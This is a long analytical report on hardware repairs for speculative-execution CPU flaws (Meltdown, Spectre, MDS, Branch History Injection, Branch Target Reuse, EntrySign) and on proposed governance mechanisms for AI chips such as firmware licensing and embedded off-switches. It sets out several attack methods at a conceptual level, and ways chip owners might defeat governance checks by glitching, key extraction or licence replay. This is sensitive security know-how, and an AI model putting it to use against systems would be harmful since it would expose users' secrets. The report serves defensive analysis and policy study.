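AMD had no Meltdown flaw to repair, but Zen 2's hardware did not fully fix variant 2. Behrens and colleagues found that with IBRS off, an application could still steer the kernel's branch predictions, as on the first Zen. Linux therefore continued to protect Zen 2 with AMD's form of retpoline, which puts a barrier before each indirect branch.

Zen 2, released 25 months after Horn's report, still left software to deal with the flaw, but it made the defences faster. The barrier added 28 cycles to an indirect branch on the Zen chip that the team tested and nothing measurable on Zen 2. Clearing the predictor took 1,088 cycles on Zen 2, down from 7,370. Zen 2 also offered IBRS, which the older chip did not.

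Arm also revised some of its cores. After Arm corrects a core, a customer still has to build a chip around it, have a factory make that chip and then put it in a phone or server. This extra stage, which Intel does not have, varies in length from one customer to the next. The release date of a corrected Arm design is therefore not comparable with the launch dates of Intel and AMD processors.

### What the mitigations cost on newer chips

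Intel told Cutress that it expected the software defence against variant 2 to slow computers by 3 to 10 percent, depending on the workload, and a hardware defence to slow them by much less. Behrens and colleagues tested how far new silicon reduced such slowdowns. They ran Linux with its default mitigations on five Intel and three AMD processors, with designs from 2014 to 2021, then turned the mitigations off one at a time to see how much each slowed the machine. The machines differed greatly in speed and number of cores, so the team compared each one only with itself. They repeated each test until the margin of error was small, because results often varied between runs by as much as the slowdown itself.

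The mitigations slowed LEBench, a set of tests of basic kernel operations, by over 30 percent on the older Intel chips but by under 3 percent on the newest. They slowed Octane 2, which tests JavaScript in a web browser, by 15 to 25 percent on both old and new chips. Programs that spent nearly all their time calculating usually ran within half a percent of their speed without the mitigations. The team found no clear slowdown in work inside virtual machines.

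To explain the difference, they measured individual mitigations in processor cycles. A dash means that the chip does not need that mitigation.

| Operation | Broadwell (2014) | Skylake, client (2015) | Cascade Lake (2019) | Ice Lake, client (2019) | Ice Lake, server (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching page tables, against Meltdown | 206 | 191 | – | – | – |
| Clearing internal buffers, against MDS | 610 | 518 | 458 | – | – |
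| Extra time per indirect branch with IBRS | 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra time per indirect branch with retpoline | 28 | 19 | 49 | 21 | 50 |
| Clearing the branch predictor (IBPB) | 5,573 | 4,537 | 340 | 2,455 | 836 |

The biggest performance gains came from dropping mitigations that newer chips didn't need. On Broadwell, the instructions that enter and leave the kernel take 89 cycles in total. Page-table isolation, the defence against Meltdown, adds two page-table switches of 206 cycles each, so entering and leaving the kernel takes more than five times as long. Cascade Lake doesn't need these switches, and its two instructions take 113 cycles. The Meltdown defence alone slowed LEBench by around 10 percent, a slowdown that the new chips eliminated.

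Most mitigations that were still needed did not get faster. Retpoline slows indirect branches more on Cascade Lake than on Broadwell, so enhanced IBRS is particularly valuable on Cascade Lake, where it adds no measurable delay to an indirect branch. The main exception is clearing the branch predictor, which Behrens thinks became faster because newer chips do in circuits at least some of the work that older ones did in microcode.

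Despite its new circuits, Cascade Lake still had to clear its buffers each time it returned from the kernel to a program, which took 458 cycles. Intel's table lists the chip as unaffected by the original MDS flaws, but the chip does need microcode and software mitigations for a closely related flaw that researchers disclosed in late 2019, within months of its launch.

JavaScript stayed slow because the flaws that matter most to browsers still had no hardware fix. Browsers protect against variant 1 by adding instructions to the code they generate from a web page. In Firefox, the instruction that sets an out-of-range list position to zero slowed Octane 2 by roughly 4 percent. A similar precaution against the processor's wrong guesses about an object's type added about 6 percent. Together, the defences against variant 1 caused around half of the slowdown. Much of the rest came from the defence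 against variant 4, another speculative flaw that researchers disclosed a few months after Spectre.

In the April 2025 edition of Intel's table, the entry for variant 1 is "Software" for every processor, including models several generations newer than Ice Lake. No processor is listed as "Not Affected" by variant 2. Of the three flaws disclosed in January 2018, Intel has removed only Meltdown from its chips.

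Behrens suggests that future processors could help with variant 1. Browsers place the same kind of protective instruction before each risky read, so a processor could recognise the pattern and handle it faster. Because browsers generate their code on the user's machine and receive updates about every six weeks, they could start using such a feature soon after chips included it, without any change to web pages.

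### Old processors stayed in use

In early 2018, some analysts expected companies to replace their computers sooner to get safer hardware, which would have helped Intel's sales. Krzanich told Pressman that the effect would be "negligible". Early in the coronavirus pandemic, CIO Dive wrote that researchers had expected faster replacement but that it hadn't happened. The article gives no sales figures, so the evidence is thin, but it agrees with Krzanich's forecast.

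The order in which the fixes arrived may explain much of this. A company that wanted safer servers in 2018 could not buy any from Intel, because Cascade Lake came out 15 months after the disclosure. By then the company had probably installed the patches and accepted the slowdown. New servers would have restored some of the lost speed but still needed software protection against both variants of Spectre.

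Many companies may also have judged the danger too small to justify the expense. Alan Priestley, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO Dive there were much easier ways to steal data than these attacks, and that an intruder who could run programs on a company's server was already a bigger problem. That argument is weaker for cloud companies, whose business is letting strangers run programs on their servers. Intel's 2017 server processors had the same flaws as older ones, and many were nearly new when the corrected version came out, although Priestley thought the oldest servers were the ones at risk.

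Behrens expected processors from 2017 and earlier to remain in use for years, and built an experimental operating system, Ward, to reduce how much the mitigations slow them down. Ward keeps other programs' secrets out of the kernel's memory map during many routine operations, so it can skip the slowest defences until it needs the rest of the kernel's memory. Checking the status of a set of files with the programming tool Git took 11.2 percent longer with Ward's mitigations than with none, and 24.6 percent longer with the standard ones. But Ward is based on a research system far simpler than Linux, and Behrens had to make changes throughout the kernel to get that result.

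## 2018 to 2026: flaws found after the first hardware fixes

By the end of 2019, buyers could get processors with new circuits designed to block Meltdown and variant 2. Researchers kept testing those circuits and the related microcode and software, and have published new attacks almost every year since. The table lists the attacks that best show how well the hurried repairs held. Each bypassed an earlier repair or used a route that the repair had left open.

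| Flaw | Disclosed | Processors affected | Layer of the repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) | May 2019 | Intel, back to at least 2008 | Microcode and operating system, then new steppings | Over 500 cycles at each return from the kernel on older chips |
| Branch History Injection | March 2022 | Intel from Cascade Lake to Alder Lake, and some Arm designs | Operating system | Extra instructions at each entry to the kernel |
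| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | Intel from the ninth generation of Core on | Microcode | A slowdown of up to 8% |
| Training Solo | May 2025 | All Intel chips with enhanced IBRS, and some Arm designs | Microcode and operating system | A detour at some of the kernel's indirect branches |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Intel, AMD and Arm, with working attacks on Intel | Software that generates code | Clearing the branch predictor when the kernel reuses certain memory |

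### Data left in the processor's buffers

A Meltdown attacker tries to read the kernel address where a secret is stored. Intel's fix made the processor enforce the permissions on kernel addresses before the secret can leak. This does not stop microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), because an MDS attacker never uses those addresses. The attacker reads some other address in a way that is bound to fail, and the processor briefly supplies data left over in one of its internal buffers. That data may belong to the kernel or to another program.

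*Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) examined the store buffer, which holds newly written values until the processor can move them to the cache. When a program reads an address it has just written, the processor takes the value from this buffer. To save time, it first compares only the last 12 bits of the read and write addresses, which give the position within a 4,096-byte page. If the read is going to fail, the processor may pass on the buffered value after only this partial match. An attacker can therefore make one of their own pages inaccessible, ask the kernel to do something that writes a secret, and read the inaccessible page at the same position as the secret.

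The team first tried this with a kernel component they had written for the purpose. After about ten writes by the kernel, they recovered a value roughly 80 percent of the time. They then attacked Linux's standard encryption library. Finding where the kernel was storing the key took five minutes, and reading enough bytes to reconstruct it took up to two more.

With default settings, these attacks on kernel data worked only on the newest processor tested, a ninth-generation Coffee Lake chip with the Meltdown fix in silicon. On the older chips, page-table isolation, the software defence against Meltdown, blocked them as a side effect by emptying the store buffer whenever the processor left the kernel. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, left page-table isolation off on the new chip, which no longer needed it for Meltdown. The new chip also leaked on one kind of failed read that was harmless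 on the older ones, and Minkin and colleagues suspected that Intel's new circuits were responsible.

Intel dealt with MDS on existing chips through new microcode, which it says makes an old instruction, VERW, also clear the processor's internal buffers. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* explains that the operating system has to run VERW before switching to software that the previous program does not trust, so owners again needed two updates, one for the microcode and one for the operating system. Clearing the buffers does not fully protect two programs that share a core at the same moment through hyper-threading. Intel did not recommend that everyone turn hyper-threading off, but told customers who could not vouch for all the software on their machines to consider how they used it. Intel's benchmarks showed little loss of speed, though PC Gamer's *Intel posts benchmarks showing performance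 impact of new CPU flaws* called them "cherry-picked".

Gruss told The Register that his team had reported a leak from another buffer to Intel in March 2018, two months after the Meltdown disclosure and five months before the launch of Whiskey Lake. Intel says that its own researchers and partners found the flaws first. The first chips with hardware protection against MDS were out by April or May 2019. If Intel started work when it received the team's report, the fix took 13 or 14 months, about as long as the one for Meltdown. That would make it less likely that the Meltdown timing was luck, although Intel may have started sooner.

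### Ways around the partition in the branch predictor

Enhanced IBRS, the hardware fix for variant 2, prevents an application from creating branch predictions that the kernel will follow. Branch History Injection bypasses this protection by exploiting the kernel's own predictions. The processor chooses a prediction using both the address of the branch and a record of the branches that ran just before it. Enhanced IBRS separates the application's predictions from the kernel's, but applications can still influence the record. An attacker can run a chosen series of branches and then call the kernel, causing the processor to use the wrong kernel prediction for the kernel's next indirect branch.

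VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, demonstrated this in 2022 using eBPF, which runs users' programs inside the Linux kernel. Horn had used the same kind of facility in 2017. The early advice was largely to deny ordinary users access to eBPF, which blocked the demonstrated attack but did not change the predictor. In 2024 the group searched the kernel for gadgets with an automated tool and read kernel memory at 3.5 kilobytes a second without eBPF. Linux developers then added instructions that clear the record of recent branches at each entry to the kernel.

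Branch Privilege Injection, which a team at ETH Zurich found in September 2024 and disclosed in May 2025, is a fault in the partition itself. The predictor records a branch's outcome slightly after the branch has run. If the program enters the kernel before then, the processor can label the new prediction as the kernel's, so an application can plant a prediction on the kernel's side of the partition. All About Industries' *Systemic Weakness CPU Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaw affected all Intel processors of the previous six years, from PCs to servers, and could expose the memory of other users on the same processor. Those six years cover most of the chips that Intel had sold with hardware protection against variant 2. Microcode could repair the flaw because the partition's design was sound and only its timing was wrong.

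Training Solo, which VUSec disclosed in the same month, showed that even a perfect partition would not have been enough. The attacker gets one piece of kernel code to leave a prediction that another piece of kernel code then follows to a gadget. Because both pieces are in the kernel, separating the application's predictions from the kernel's doesn't stop the attack. One version works on every Intel processor with enhanced IBRS, including the newest design of the time, which had hardware protection against Branch History Injection. The group also found two hardware faults. One affects the second and third generations of Xeon Scalable, including Cascade Lake, Intel's first server processor with a silicon fix for variant 2.

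IBPB, the barrier that clears old predictions, has also had faults. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that buggy microcode let some predictions survive the barrier on two recent Intel core designs, and built an attack in which one program spies on another. Even a correct barrier has to run at the right time. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT described an attack called TONTOU, in which an ordinary Linux program times a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor has cleaned its predictor but before the kernel uses it. According to The Hacker News, the attack then corrupts the predictions again. It took 18 minutes to read the Linux password file, according to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*.

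After eight years of patches, the two largest makers of PC processors disagreed on whether a new attack, TONTOU, needed a fix. Bada reports that AMD issued one and Intel did not. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) treats the attack as a relative of Branch History Injection that existing guidance covers, and says the company has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors.

### Branch Target Reuse and the wait for a patch

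Many programs generate machine code as they run. Browsers do this with the JavaScript in web pages, and the Linux kernel does it with small filters that ordinary users can install. When the program no longer needs a piece of generated code, it deletes it and puts something else in the same memory. The processor notices that the instructions have changed, but it may keep its old predictions about where to jump. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) exploits these leftovers in three steps:

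1. The attacker installs a filter in the kernel and runs it, so that the processor learns where the filter begins.
2. The attacker removes the filter and installs a second one that overlaps the same memory.
3. The kernel runs the second filter, and the processor speculatively jumps to where the first one began. That address is now in the middle of an instruction. Read from there, the bytes form different instructions, which the attacker has chosen.

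The attack leaks only 8 bytes a second on a recent Intel processor with mitigations enabled. An attacker can still find the secret by following the kernel's own records from one address to the next. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that stealing the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) takes three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration. VUSec also found the attack feasible in Firefox, at an estimated few tens of bytes a second, but did not complete a working exploit there.

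The processor makers replied that software should use IBPB, which they already supplied. Linux now clears the predictor on all cores before it reuses a filter's memory, and tries to avoid such reuse. Oracle randomized the location of the code that its GraalVM software generates. Mozilla is relying mainly on Firefox running each website in a separate process. Clearing the predictor is slow on many chips, but few owners are likely to notice because the kernel has to do it only when it loads a filter into previously used memory. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026), Linux skips this step if the code that calls the filters already uses retpoline. Retpoline, Google's workaround of January 2018, thus still blocked an attack that the newer hardware defence did not stop.

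The Linux repair spread slowly, even though it needed neither microcode nor a computer maker.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early July | Developers add the repair to the main version of Linux |
| 29 July | An Intel engineer tells distributors that versions for older kernels are available |
| 30 September | VUSec publishes the attack and working code |
| 12 October | Red Hat issues the repair for its current versions 9 and 10 |
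| 26 and 28 October | Red Hat issues it for two older releases with extended support |

The Intel engineer's notice, *Backports available* (Gupta, 2026), called the change "hardening", and the entry in the US vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-64508 Detail* (NVD), described it in similar terms. Red Hat rated the flaw as medium. These descriptions did not reveal that a working exploit existed, so distributors had little reason to hurry, and Red Hat's customers waited 12 days for a fix after the exploit became public. The developers had kept the secret better than in 2017, but as a result some of the people who had to deliver the patch seem not to have known how urgent it was.

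### Closing one path or securing the mechanism

None of these attacks brought back Meltdown. Minkin and colleagues found that failed reads of kernel data leaked information on older chips but not on the ninth-generation chip. Intel's later processors have also stayed immune to the original attack. The fix lasted because it enforces a narrow rule that a designer can state and test: a program must not get data from a page marked as the kernel's.

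Meltdown, Foreshadow and MDS all exploit processors that let later instructions use the result of a read that is about to fail. Intel first stopped such reads from supplying data from the kernel's pages and the innermost cache, and only later from the processor's internal buffers. A designer could instead have made every failing read return nothing useful, wherever the data came from. AMD's processors were immune to both Meltdown and MDS, which suggests that they came closer to this design, although researchers later found other kinds of leaks in them.

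Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for Spectre. A branch predictor uses past behaviour to guess what comes next, and new attacks keep exploiting parts of that past that existing defences don't cover: the record of recent branches, the kernel's own earlier jumps, or code that no longer exists. To secure the whole mechanism, chipmakers would have to specify everything that may influence a prediction and everything that a discarded instruction may leave behind. Kocher and colleagues called for rules of this kind in 2018. Chipmakers have not fully adopted them and still rely on software to defend against variant 1.

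### EntrySign: a failure in the update channel

Microcode updates helped repair most of these flaws, but they are safe only if processors reject any update that their maker has not signed. In early 2025, Google security researchers revealed that AMD's processors could be made to accept forged updates. The flaw, EntrySign, affected AMD's Zen designs from the first generation, launched in 2017, through the fifth.

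An AMD microcode update contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The processor stores a short fingerprint of AMD's public key and first checks that the key in the update has the same fingerprint. AMD computed the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a function that resists forgery only while its key is secret. AMD used the same AES-CMAC key across several generations of chips, and had taken it from an example in a published US government standard. Anyone who recognised it could construct a different public key that had the same fingerprint and whose private key they knew, and then sign any microcode they liked.

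To exploit EntrySign, an attacker needed administrator control of the machine, not just of a virtual machine on it, and the forged microcode disappeared at the next reset. An attacker with that much control can usually take what they want without changing the microcode. The flaw is serious when the attacker is the machine's owner. Some cloud customers, for example, rely on the processor to hide their data from the cloud company, and OpenNET announced EntrySign as a way to bypass SEV-SNP, AMD's version of that protection.

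AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update that replaced the weak fingerprint function with a secure one. Because an owner could still have restarted the machine and loaded a forged update before the fix, AMD also changed the firmware of a separate security processor on the chip so that the fix loads first. Owners had to install a new BIOS and restart. Remote attestation could then show customers that the machine had the fix. Google had reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD was sending fixes to its customers by December.

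AMD could do this only because the check was partly in microcode. If AMD had built all of it into fixed circuits, the same mistake would probably have lasted until owners bought new processors.

### Whether the patches were enough

A defender of the industry's approach could point out that criminals do not seem to have used these flaws on a large scale. They could argue that it matters little that no single repair was complete, because researchers find each flaw and companies patch it before attackers exploit it.

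There is some evidence that attackers have rarely used these flaws. Intel says it knows of no real-world use of MDS, which it considers hard to exploit outside a laboratory. Cloudflare, which has more reason to worry than most companies because it runs strangers' code on shared servers, found no sign that anyone had used one particular side-channel attack on its service in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News. OpenCVE's *bpf* (2026), which covers one of the two Branch Target Reuse entries, shows that the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, but this record dates from before the exploit came out.

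Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* gives another reason for the apparent lack of real-world attacks. Academic attacks often rest on unrealistic assumptions, and some earlier attacks on cloud servers required malware already on the host. But the same article describes VMScape, a 2025 attack from ETH Zurich that lets a rented virtual machine steal data from the host's software without malware on the host. It works on all five generations of AMD's Zen and on Intel's Coffee Lake.

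Most of the evidence about real-world attacks comes from companies with a reputation to protect, and the attacks leave few traces. The evidence also does not show that patching prevented thefts. Most machines were still unpatched in early 2018, yet there was no wave of thefts, as would be expected if patches were what stopped criminals. More likely, criminals have easier ways to steal data, such as deceptive emails, and do not need an attack that reads 8 bytes a second.

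An intelligence agency may want a single key from one well-defended machine, can prepare for months, and would try to hide its success. The lack of known criminal campaigns is therefore weak evidence that the repairs would hold against a state.

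## 2024 to 2026: which AI chip governance features need new silicon

Governance features for AI chips have to withstand more than most Spectre patches do, because the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who keeps the chip in their own building, can take it apart, and may be a state. Unlike people who install a Spectre patch and want it to work, an owner under an export ban may want a licence check to fail.

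Researchers have published most of the detailed proposals since 2024. The proposals divide roughly as the 2018 repairs did, with some that firmware could bring to chips already in use and others that need new circuits. A third group, which played no part in 2018, is hardware that a technician could add to a server without changing the chip.

### What current AI chips already provide

Much of the groundwork for AI chip governance already exists because chipmakers had commercial reasons to build it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that similar mechanisms stop iPhones from installing unauthorised apps and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

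Most of the papers use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for AI, as their example. It has these relevant parts:

- Secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware before the chip may start.
- Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up. The counter sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so the owner can't return to an earlier one.
- Device keys, which Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory, let the chip sign reports about its identity and software.
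- A trusted execution environment keeps code and data away from the rest of the machine, much as SGX enclaves do on Intel processors.
- Performance counters record operations, data traffic and power use.

Nvidia designed the security features mainly for cloud computing, where customers share machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a warning from the research organisation RAND that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a common physical attack. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when secure boot checks the signature. A chip without protection against such glitches may accept the forged firmware.

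### Matching features to layers

The table sorts seven proposed features by the shallowest layer that could deliver a useful version of each. The sorting is partly inference, because many of the papers rate a feature's readiness without saying which layer it needs.

| Feature | Already on chips like the H100 | Missing | Shallowest workable layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Device key, trusted execution environment | Servers at known places, and better protection for the key | Software or firmware |
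| Offline licensing | Secure boot, rollback protection | The licence check, and perhaps enough secure memory | Firmware |
| Workload attestation | Signed reports, trusted execution environment | Support for large clusters | Software on one server; probably new hardware for clusters |
| Compute metering | Performance counters | Counters that the owner cannot falsify | Firmware for a weak version; new hardware for a strong one |
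| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Encrypted connection to the host computer | Encryption on the fastest links | Probably new silicon |
| Built-in off-switches | Nothing equivalent | Security circuits spread across the chip | New silicon |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | Nothing equivalent | A casing, sensors and a response to intrusion | Server or circuit board |

The feature closest to use is location verification, which times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's challenge came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the position. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers, costing under $1 million over several years, would be enough. Nvidia already seems to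 offer an optional version, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article from early 2026.

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies but gains little by it, because a regulator can treat a chip as misplaced if its replies are too slow to rule that out. Speeding replies up is more useful, because servers have to allow for delays from indirect routes and queues on the internet when they convert time into distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an owner with a private fibre line could avoid those delays and make a chip appear closer than it is. Extracting the chip's private key would work even better, because the owner could load it onto another device in a permitted country. Researchers used Foreshadow to extract keys of this kind from Intel processors, even though Intel had tried to protect them.

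Workload attestation would let a developer prove, without revealing the model, that a safety test had run on a particular model, for example, or that training had not used a forbidden dataset. In the version closest to use, the server's processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software and data they loaded, and an auditor checks that record against detailed logs. In April 2025, Nvidia's protected mode did not yet extend beyond a single server, according to Petrie and Aarne, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands of chips. A developer can also turn the protected mode off and do other work unrecorded. Attestation in software can therefore support an honest claim but cannot stop anyone from breaking a rule.

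Metering addresses a gap in the European Union's AI Act. The act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures. The H100's counters already record the necessary numbers, but engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter and the most vulnerable to cheating.

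Even a counter that nobody has tampered with would need careful design, because chips in a cluster constantly exchange partial results and could count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own count, it would report 5,000. They propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work has reached it and send the list along with its data. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips normally exchange.

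Limits on chip-to-chip links would stop an owner from combining chips into a cluster large enough for the biggest training runs. The manufacturer could fix which chips may communicate with each other at full speed, or a regulator could set an adjustable cap on how many may do so. Either limit could work by encrypting everything a chip sends and giving the keys only to approved chips. The H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt its connection to the host computer. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, NVLink, Nvidia's much faster link between chips, would probably need such circuits too.

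An existing chip might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic with its ordinary computing circuits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would use roughly 3 percent of an H100's computing power, which many owners could tolerate, but nobody has worked out how to move the keys safely. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, and they are also becoming less useful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Large training runs might no longer need fast links by the time new chips restricted them.

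### Enclosures and other additions to the server

Enclosures need new hardware but not new silicon. A typical design surrounds the chip or server with a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors can detect. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace for inspectors to find, while a tamper-responsive one immediately erases the keys or permanently disables the chip. Proposed ways to disable the chip include burning out vital components with a stored electrical charge and destroying the chip with heat from a reactive material on its surface.

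Security engineers have sealed small cryptographic devices in this way for decades. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines together offered four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard. AI chips are harder to seal because they run so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier without giving an attacker a way in. Chips in large data centres also fail regularly, and technicians can't open a sealed box to replace a part.

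A tamper-evident version could be much simpler. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting such methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. They aim for a design that data centres could use within one to three years. But inspectors would need access to the site, which a rival state might refuse. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though they find it hard to say what this would cost per chip.

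The enclosure is one half of a larger proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The other half is a small "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules. Ideally it would sit on the chip, where tampering is hardest. To save time, Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network controller, which carries data between the AI chip and other servers. Large operators such as Amazon already fit their own controllers, so the controller can be changed without Nvidia redesigning its chips. However, a guarantee processor there could monitor only the traffic that leaves the server, and it would have to read the chip's memory over a connection where a skilled attacker might falsify the data.

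### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, by James Petrie, gives the most detailed plan for changing chips that customers already own. Two earlier reports, from CNAS and RAND, had outlined proposals for offline licensing. Petrie looked for the simplest version that could work soon.

A licence in this design is a small file that a regulator signs. It names one chip, carries a serial number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example in the paper grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week of continuous use at a typical clock speed. The chip handles licences as follows:

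1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The chip works normally while the allowance counts down. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence, and without one it does no further computing.

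Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every chip can count them, and the firmware doesn't have to work out what the chip is doing. Petrie therefore expected the work to be simpler than the cryptocurrency-mining limits Nvidia added to some of its graphics chips in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of workload.

Existing security features provide most of the protection. Secure boot stops the owner from loading firmware that lacks the check, and rollback protection stops them from going back to a version from before the check was added. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature also prevents the owner from substituting another key.

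The weakest part may be the record of used licences. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory, use a licence, then restore the copy and use the same licence again. One-way fuses on the chip would prevent this, since nobody can reset them, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The chip could then keep running for roughly that long after a regulator decided to cut it off, or longer if the owner had saved up licences. Public documents do not show how many fuses the H100 has left. The chip could avoid the problem by generating a random number at each start for the regulator to sign, but the owner would then have to contact the regulator after every restart.

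A signed release with a security hole would also cause lasting trouble, because rollback protection blocks only versions older than the one the chip has recorded. Owners who have not yet moved past the faulty release could install it and stay on it indefinitely. The paper therefore recommends thorough testing before every release, which conflicts with the aim of moving quickly. Intel withdrew its faulty microcode of January 2018 after two weeks, and owners had good reason to replace it, but an owner who wanted to escape chip licensing would keep the faulty release.

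Licences could help ensure that owners install later updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should state the oldest firmware version it will work with, so that an owner who ignored an update would eventually run out of usable licences. The first installation is harder to enforce, because a chip without the licence check runs without a licence. Unless the law compelled owners to install it, the regulator would need another way to persuade them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

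### Off-switches in the circuits

A year later, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed a design meant to withstand attackers who can defeat firmware. The chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple operation essential to the chip. One block might route a packet of data left or right, and another might perform part of an addition.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls with each operation. If the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. This doesn't require a shutdown signal, which would not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

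The two designs differ mainly in how many checks an attacker has to defeat and whether anyone can change those checks later.

| | Licensing in firmware | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In the chip's firmware | In thousands of separate circuits |
| Where the regulator's public key is | In the firmware file | In the wiring of each block |
| What prevents reuse of a licence | A record of used serial numbers | A new random number for each licence |
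| What an attacker has to defeat | A single check | Most of the blocks, without damaging the logic beside them |
| Chips already sold | An update can reach them | Out of reach |
| Repair of a flaw in the check | Another update | Probably new chips |

An attacker might get past a firmware licence check with one well-timed voltage glitch, but defeating embedded blocks would mean glitching thousands of separate circuits, which could run their checks at random moments. Someone with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, would need to make thousands of precise cuts on every chip. The main design also stores no secrets on the chip, since the block needs only the regulator's public key, which does not help anyone forge a licence.

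All this takes up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough, because protecting such circuits against glitches and side channels takes extra area, as makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found. But blocks ten times larger would still use only 5 percent of the transistors, and a manufacturer could fit fewer blocks. Fitting them into a crowded design and persuading Nvidia to include them will probably be harder than finding the space.

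A mistake in the blocks would be serious because they are all alike. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer's critique of the earlier CNAS and RAND proposals, argues that the effort an attack takes should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A software bug that works on every chip doesn't meet that standard, and neither would a logical error copied into 10,000 identical blocks. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. A block of that design would hold the same 10,000 secret bits as the regulator, and each licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and have to guess the other 25 needed for a licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year.

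Mixed designs reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but they do not make the blocks repairable. AMD could fix EntrySign with an update because part of its signature check was in microcode. By the same reasoning, an error in a check made entirely of wiring would last as long as the chip, as would a public key whose private counterpart had leaked or an error that locked out legitimate owners. Rohlf argues more generally that hardware features are harder to defeat but less flexible. A regulator might reasonably want firmware for the rules that may change and a small amount of wiring to protect the firmware. CNAS proposed something close to this in 2024, a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware and licence are up to date.

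### Published time estimates

The table compares estimates for each kind of change. Besides the named works, it includes an informal estimate from a 2026 forum post, based on the writer's personal experience and conversations with semiconductor companies.

| Source | Change | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 2026 | Software or firmware | One to two months | Judgement, with industry contacts |
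| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* | Firmware licensing | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version, deployment within a year | Rough guess |
| Forum post, 2026 | Simple addition to the circuit board | A few months | Judgement, with industry contacts |
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosure | 1 to 3 years | Judgement; a project target |
| Forum post, 2026 | Circuits on the chip | Over 2 years | Judgement, with industry contacts |
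| CNAS | Adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years | Judgement, made in January 2024 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Circuits or boards of all leading AI chips | 1 to 4 years | Rough guess |
| Petrie and Aarne | Replacement of older chips at the frontier | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years | Data from Epoch AI |
| Ansari, citing the CNAS authors | Wide deployment after development | A further 4 years | Judgement |

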